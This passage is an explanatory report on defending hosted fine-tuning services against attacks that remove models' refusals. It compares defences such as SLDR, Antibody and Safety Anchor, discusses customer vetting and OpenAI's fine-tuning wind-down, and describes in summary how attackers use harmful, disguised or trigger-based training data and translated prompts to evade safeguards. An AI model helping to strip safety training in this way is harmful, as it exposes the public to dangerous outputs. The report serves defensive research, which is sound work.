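SLDR repairs the model after the customer's training is finished, without changing the training itself. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) first looked for the layers with the most influence on refusals. They raised and lowered each layer's weights by 10% or 20% and counted how often the model refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill time". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the weights in layer 13 increased refusals the most, while raising those in layer 12 reduced them the most.

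After a customer fine-tunes the model, the operator repairs those two layers with a small LoRA adapter trained on 100 dangerous requests with safe replies. For each new prompt, the system compares the model's activations with those for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and switches the adapter on only if they are closer to the harmful set.

This switching protects accuracy on the customer's task. In a news classification test, accuracy was 84.3% with switching and 72.7% when the adapter was always on, with almost no difference in harmful replies. The choice of layers seems less important. Without a defence, Mistral-7B gave harmful replies to 49.4% of dangerous prompts. An adapter on the two selected layers reduced this to 0.1%, and one on the other layers reduced it to 0.2%.

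### How well the methods worked

Each of the three papers compared its own method with Lisa and with ordinary fine-tuning. In the table, "harmful replies" is the share of the fine-tuned model's replies to dangerous prompts that a moderation model flagged. The task score is the average over four tasks in the first two tests and the accuracy on film reviews in the third. The results from Zhang and colleagues are averages over datasets with 0% to 20% harmful data.

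| Test | Defence | Harmful replies | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama-2-7B, 20% harmful data | None | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| | Lisa | 15.3% | 61.0% |
| | Antibody | 7.0% | 63.5% |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, 10% harmful data | None | 70.7% | 78.1% |
| | Lisa | 52.5% | 73.5% |
| | Safety Anchor | 5.7% | 78.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0–20% harmful data | None | 11.5% | 92.4% |
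| | Lisa | 1.7% | 74.2% |
| | SLDR | 0.1% | 92.3% |

All three new methods beat Lisa with little or no loss in task performance, but the table can't be used to rank them against one another. Lisa removed about a quarter of the harmful replies in one test and 85% in another, although both used Llama 3.1 models of the same size. Results without a defense also varied widely. After training on film reviews with 10% harmful data, Lu and colleagues' undefended model gave harmful replies to 67.8% of dangerous prompts and Zhang and colleagues' to 11.4%. The two studies used different moderation models, which may explain part of the gap.

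The averages also include some weak results. Antibody reduced harmful replies to between 1% and 2% on three of its four tasks, but only to 24.2% on general instructions, where training ran for 100 passes through the data instead of 20. It also began to fail when the step size was ten times the usual value. Safety Anchor worked with up to 30% harmful data. SLDR worked even when all the data was harmful, with 0.2% harmful replies compared with 36.7% for the undefended model.

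### When training continues

Many defences work only until the attacker trains for longer. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six earlier defences to four open-weight models in *A Few Steps Further*. They then trained each model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, at three step sizes, and scored from 0 to 1 how useful its replies were to someone with a harmful request.

In all 72 runs with a defence, the model's harmfulness score was higher at the end than at the start, by 0.372 on average. A defence can still be useful if it leaves the model much safer than an undefended one. For Llama-3.1-8B at the largest step size, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, barely below the undefended model's 0.528. One defence kept one model's score below 0.07 throughout, but that model was already much less capable before the attack.

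Zloczower and colleagues attribute this erosion to how developers build the defences. Each defence protects against a limited simulated attack, such as a single step of harmful training, and further training takes the model beyond what the simulation covered.

### TamperBench

Developers usually test their own defences against attacks and settings they have chosen. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test for open-weight models. For most attacks, they tried 40 combinations of training settings on each model and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. The limit on lost score matters because an attacker has little use for a model that agrees to everything but can no longer answer competently.

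At least one attack succeeded on each of the 21 models, including five with published defences. Every model's highest harmfulness score was above 0.74 out of 1. The researchers also rebuilt seven defences, and none reliably withstood the attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

Most of these failures occurred because the attacks were stronger, not because the original claims couldn't be reproduced. Hossain and colleagues found that Booster and T-Vaccine worked against attacks like those in the original papers. SDD also worked, but only after they raised its step size to 40 times the published value, and its results didn't exactly match the original ones. The clearest failure to reproduce was RSN-Tune, which is meant to stop harmless fine-tuning from weakening refusals. They found no benefit from their own version or from the original code.

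### What changes on a hosted service

The studies of open-weight models describe an attacker who has the weights and can train for as long as they like. A customer fine-tuning a hosted model can't, because the operator decides how many steps to run and how large they are. The operator can also apply a defence throughout training, not only beforehand. Antibody, Safety Anchor and SLDR all need this control over training, but neither Zloczower and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues tested any of them.

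Control over training isn't enough by itself. Lisa is active throughout training, yet Lu and colleagues found that it and other earlier defences failed within ten passes through the data. Safety Anchor held for 50 passes in the same comparison, which is encouraging, but nobody outside the team that developed it appears to have repeated the test.

The amount of harmful training also varies widely between studies. In Lu and colleagues' main test, the model trained on 100 harmful examples for 20 passes, or 2,000 harmful examples counting repeats. That count was 20,000 in SLDR's test with entirely harmful data and 27,000 in Zloczower and colleagues' attack.

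An operator could limit the number of training steps, but the effect on honest customers would depend on their task. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with 10% harmful data and no defence, increasing the dataset from 500 to 2,000 examples raised harmful replies from 3.5% to 30.7%. Accuracy on film reviews improved by less than a percentage point, so a limit would barely affect a customer with that task. On school maths, with Booster as the defence, Nguyen and colleagues found that going from 500 to 2,500 examples raised accuracy from 13.3% to 19.9% and harmful replies from 1.6% to 44.5%. If the operator allows further training of a fine-tuned model, the limit would also have to apply across all of a customer's jobs.

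The TamperBench experiment most similar to a hosted service used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With its settings tuned to that attack, Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Defences that fail against an unlimited attacker can therefore still help an operator, though they need testing on each base model. The tests of Antibody, Safety Anchor and SLDR only simulated a hosted service, using open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

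### Openly harmful data and disguised data

These experiments trained models on openly harmful examples, usually dangerous questions paired with compliant answers. TamperBench includes attacks that other researchers had designed to be covert, but Hossain and colleagues ran them with entirely harmful data. The results are therefore not direct evidence of how well a defence would work against a disguised dataset, which probably varies between defences.

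Antibody has the most obvious problem, because it reduces an example's weight only if the model is inclined to refuse the request, and a disguised example may give the model no reason to refuse. In the batch of 16, such an example could score 2 like the others and keep its full 6.25% of the weight. Antibody scores examples one at a time, so it can miss examples that look harmless individually, much as pointwise detection can. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a different set of harmful examples from the one used to prepare the model. The scores still separated them from harmless examples, but this second set was openly harmful too.

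Safety Anchor and SLDR can work without recognising harmful training data, provided the attacker's later prompts produce activations similar to those for ordinary dangerous questions. Lu and colleagues tested this on models trained to behave harmfully when a prompt contained a trigger. Without a defence, the trigger raised the share of harmful replies from 3.2% to 65.7%. With Safety Anchor, the model gave harmful replies to 4.7% of prompts with the trigger, compared with 31.4% with Lisa. This is the best evidence that limiting what training can change could stop an attack that ordinary safety evaluations miss. But the anchors were ordinary dangerous questions, and a request in a code that the attacker has taught the model might produce quite different activations.

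SLDR can offer little protection when a prompt looks unfamiliar. When dangerous requests were translated into Zulu, which models handle less well than more widely spoken languages, the model gave harmful replies 66.8% of the time without a defence and 61.5% with SLDR. The test doesn't show whether the system failed to switch the adapter on or the adapter failed to restore the refusal, but either would be a serious weakness against coded prompts.

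Emergent misalignment is a different problem because harmless questions can trigger it. SLDR would probably send those questions to the unrepaired model, and Safety Anchor is designed to let the model's activations on them change freely.

Researchers could test these defences against the eight attacks that Egler and colleagues used for their auditing agent. They could run each attack with and without the defences, then prompt the resulting models as an attacker would. This would show which kinds of disguised data the defences can make harmless.

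## Restricting who may fine-tune

An operator can also restrict who may fine-tune and which models they may use. This can work even against a dataset identical to an honest customer's, because the operator doesn't need to find anything wrong with the data. The limit on pointwise detection applies only to what an operator can learn from single samples, and the operator can also consider a customer's identity, contract and past conduct. However, a rule that excludes unknown customers will also exclude some who are honest.

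### What each restriction adds

An identity check ties an account to a real person or company. It doesn't establish what the customer intends, and an attacker can get past it with stolen documents or by taking over an honest customer's account. The main benefit is that an attacker who is banned after failing an audit can't so easily open a new account and try again.

Approving customers individually lets the operator ask what the model is for before any data arrives. The manufacturer can explain that K7 is a valve and produce a parts catalogue. An attacker has to invent a business that fits the disguised dataset, and then send prompts that fit the business too. Some attackers will manage this, and a dishonest employee of a real manufacturer wouldn't need to invent anything.

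Limiting which models customers can fine-tune is the only restriction that still helps when every check has failed, because a weak model is still weak without its safeguards. Fine-tuning can teach it new things, but the attacker must already know them to put them in the dataset. An operator could therefore let everyone fine-tune its weaker models and reserve the strongest for approved customers.

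Reviewing an account over time can reveal patterns that don't show up in any single job, such as a file resubmitted with small changes after each rejection, or an insurer's model that starts receiving questions about chemistry. This review works better against repeated misuse than against a patient attacker, who may behave well for months and needs only one successful job.

Price is a poor substitute for any of these restrictions. The 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Microsoft pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when its cost reaches $5,000, but the cap is meant to control bills, and the customer can resume the job.

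### How vetting changes the numbers

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 applicants are attackers, each submitting one fine-tuning job, and that vetting turns away 80% of the attackers and 10% of the honest applicants. Vetting would then reject 999 honest applicants and admit 8,991, along with 2 attackers. An audit with a 56.2% detection rate would miss 0.9 attacks on average, compared with 4.4 without vetting.

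If vetting admits a share a of attackers and a share h of honest applicants, it multiplies the odds that a remaining job is an attack by:

a / h

The ratio here is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. Vetting that rejected both groups at the same rate would reduce the number of customers without changing the odds.

Good vetting also makes the audit's flags less reliable, because there are fewer attacks left to find. At a 1% false positive rate, only about one flagged job in 81 would be a real attack, down from one in 19. Reviewers who see almost nothing but false alarms may stop taking flags seriously.

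The 80% and 10% figures are only illustrative. The example also assumes that attackers who pass vetting are no harder to detect afterwards, which is optimistic because someone who can fake a convincing company can probably disguise a dataset well too.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

In August 2023, OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5, which let customers start jobs without the company's involvement. OpenAI later said that thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. It did not extend the service to its newer models. In April 2026, its public documentation listed no GPT-5 model as available for fine-tuning, and OpenAI began to close the service the following month. The table combines the dates in OpenAI's *Deprecations* with those in a later version of the page.

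| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't create new jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can't create new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

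A customer who trains a GPT-4.1 model on the last permitted day can therefore use it for about eight days. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

In an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, the company gave three related reasons for its decision: newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, prompting them is now cheaper and faster, and OpenAI was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Customers suspected other motives. One wondered in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* whether the company wanted to save money, and another suggested a shortage of computing power in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*.

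None of these explanations mentions fine-tuning attacks. OpenAI announced the January shutdown of GPT-4.1 three months ahead, although it promises on the same page to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. The page gives no reason for the shorter notice, which alone is far too little evidence to conclude that attacks were the cause.

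The wind-down still restricts access, but based on customers' past use rather than their trustworthiness. An attacker who had fine-tuned a model before May and kept using it could still create fine-tuning jobs after July, while a hospital that first considered fine-tuning in June could not.

### What customers can still fine-tune

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform and is closing fine-tuning more slowly than OpenAI. In February 2026 it extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) mentions hundreds of customers and trillions of tokens processed by fine-tuned versions of the two models, so there was still demand. A schedule Microsoft published in mid-2026 makes similar exceptions for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Under that schedule, new customers lost access to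 all of these models in October, when the original versions retired.

| Model | Fine-tuning through OpenAI | Fine-tuning through Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 |
| o4-mini | Closed | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 |
| GPT-5 | Never opened to self-serve customers | Invited customers only |

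The clearest example of approved access is Microsoft's reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, which left preview in May 2026 but remained invitation-only. Microsoft tells interested customers to contact their account team, but its guide doesn't say how it chooses whom to invite. The reasons may be commercial or technical, so an invitation shouldn't count as a security check unless Microsoft says what it checks.

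Approval would be especially useful for this training method, because the customer supplies a grader instead of example answers. Microsoft can read a grader written in Python, and it runs the code without network access. It is also privately testing graders that run on a remote server. With a remote grader, the operator would receive only the scores and couldn't inspect the rule that produced them. Kim and Choi found that scores alone can pass on a hidden preference, so the operator would rely more on its knowledge of the customer and on tests of the finished model.

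Microsoft also hosts fine-tuning of open-weight models, and lists Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Ministral 3B and gpt-oss-20b among its additions. In October 2025 Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI staff, launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. The operators of these services can restrict who uses their computers, but they can't stop anyone from downloading the models and fine-tuning them elsewhere.

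According to Sawers, in May 2026 Google still offered managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models, and Amazon still offered it for Anthropic's Claude. Sawers doesn't say which versions customers could fine-tune or what checks they faced. The version matters because a company can offer fine-tuning on a small or old model that has the same brand name as its best one.

Customers can hardly fine-tune OpenAI's frontier models. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as generally available to use, but Microsoft's lists of OpenAI models for fine-tuning, from earlier in the year, go no further than GPT-5. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and OpenAI will withdraw the original version from its own API on 11 December 2026.

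### Why not just use public weights?

A sceptic could argue that restricting hosted fine-tuning achieves very little, because an attacker can download an open-weight model and train it with no operator watching. If that model is good enough for the attacker's project, denying them access to a hosted model does not stop them.

The usual reply is that the strongest hosted models are more capable, so a successful attack on one gives the attacker help that no public model can. Whether this is right depends on how much better the hosted models are at the particular dangerous skill after someone has tried hard to elicit it. A difference in average benchmark scores isn't enough to establish that.

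OpenAI measured something close to that gap before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning while it browsed the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into practice systems.

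Even after determined fine-tuning, these public weights still performed worse than o3, a model OpenAI hosted at the time, which supports the reply. The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Two other findings support the sceptic. OpenAI rated o3 itself below "High", a level of dangerous capability defined in its risk framework, in both fields, so the hosted model's lead did not take it to that level. The maliciously trained gpt-oss may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier, so attackers who couldn't get it could have used something similar.

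The August 2025 comparison is now more than a year old, and both hosted and open-weight models have changed since. OpenAI is retiring o3 on the same day as GPT-5 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as o3's replacement. Microsoft added DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model, to its catalogue in May 2026. Finding out whether the gap has grown or shrunk would require giving the best public model of late 2026 the same treatment and comparing it with the best hosted one.

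Even without that test, the sceptic's case is much stronger for some hosted models than for others. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and public models have probably caught up with it on many tasks, so closing it to fine-tuning takes little away from an attacker. Opening GPT-6 Astra to fine-tuning would give an attacker more. If public models reach a hosted model's level after a year, restricting that model gives others a year to prepare, and the operator can relax the rule once the gap has closed.

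### What small firms and researchers lose

OpenAI's reasons for withdrawing make sense for many customers. If a better model now gets the format right from a written instruction, the insurer no longer needs a fine-tuned model for its claim summaries. But in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one developer who creates characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 finds that prompts and retrieved documents don't keep a personality consistent. Customers also lose the money they spent on training, since they can't take the weights with them when the model shuts down.

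Invitation schemes tend to favour large customers, who already have an account team to ask. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools. Voss argues that a small elite of firms with their own specialists and computers is training models more than ever, while everyone else has turned to improving the prompts and software around a model. A small firm that still needs fine-tuning can use an open-weight model. But Microsoft warns that training on machines the firm manages through Microsoft requires a large quota of computing capacity, which many customers lack.

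Moving honest customers to public weights also creates a safety risk. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and the operator of a hosted service tests for this before release. A small firm that runs its own copy of Llama has to do the testing itself and may not know it should.

Researchers who test these defences may be the hardest group to replace. Qi, Egler, Davies, Dubiński and their colleagues all ran experiments through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. New groups already can't repeat that work there, and after 6 January no outside group will be able to. An outside group could use Microsoft's service only if it was already a customer or received an invitation. The evidence for most of the newer defences comes only from small open-weight models, and it will become harder to find out whether they work on a commercial service.

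A researcher testing a fine-tuning service uploads the same data as an attacker, so inspecting the file can't distinguish them, but approving researchers in advance can. An operator could give named researchers separate accounts for fine-tuning a current model, agree with them on which dangerous topics to leave out, keep the resulting models away from other users, and promise not to ban anyone for attacks within those terms. Few people would need this access, so it would add little risk compared with reopening the service to everyone.

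The operator would still choose who examines its defences, and it might prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. A government institute or a university consortium could select the researchers instead, with the operator able to reject an applicant only for a stated security reason.
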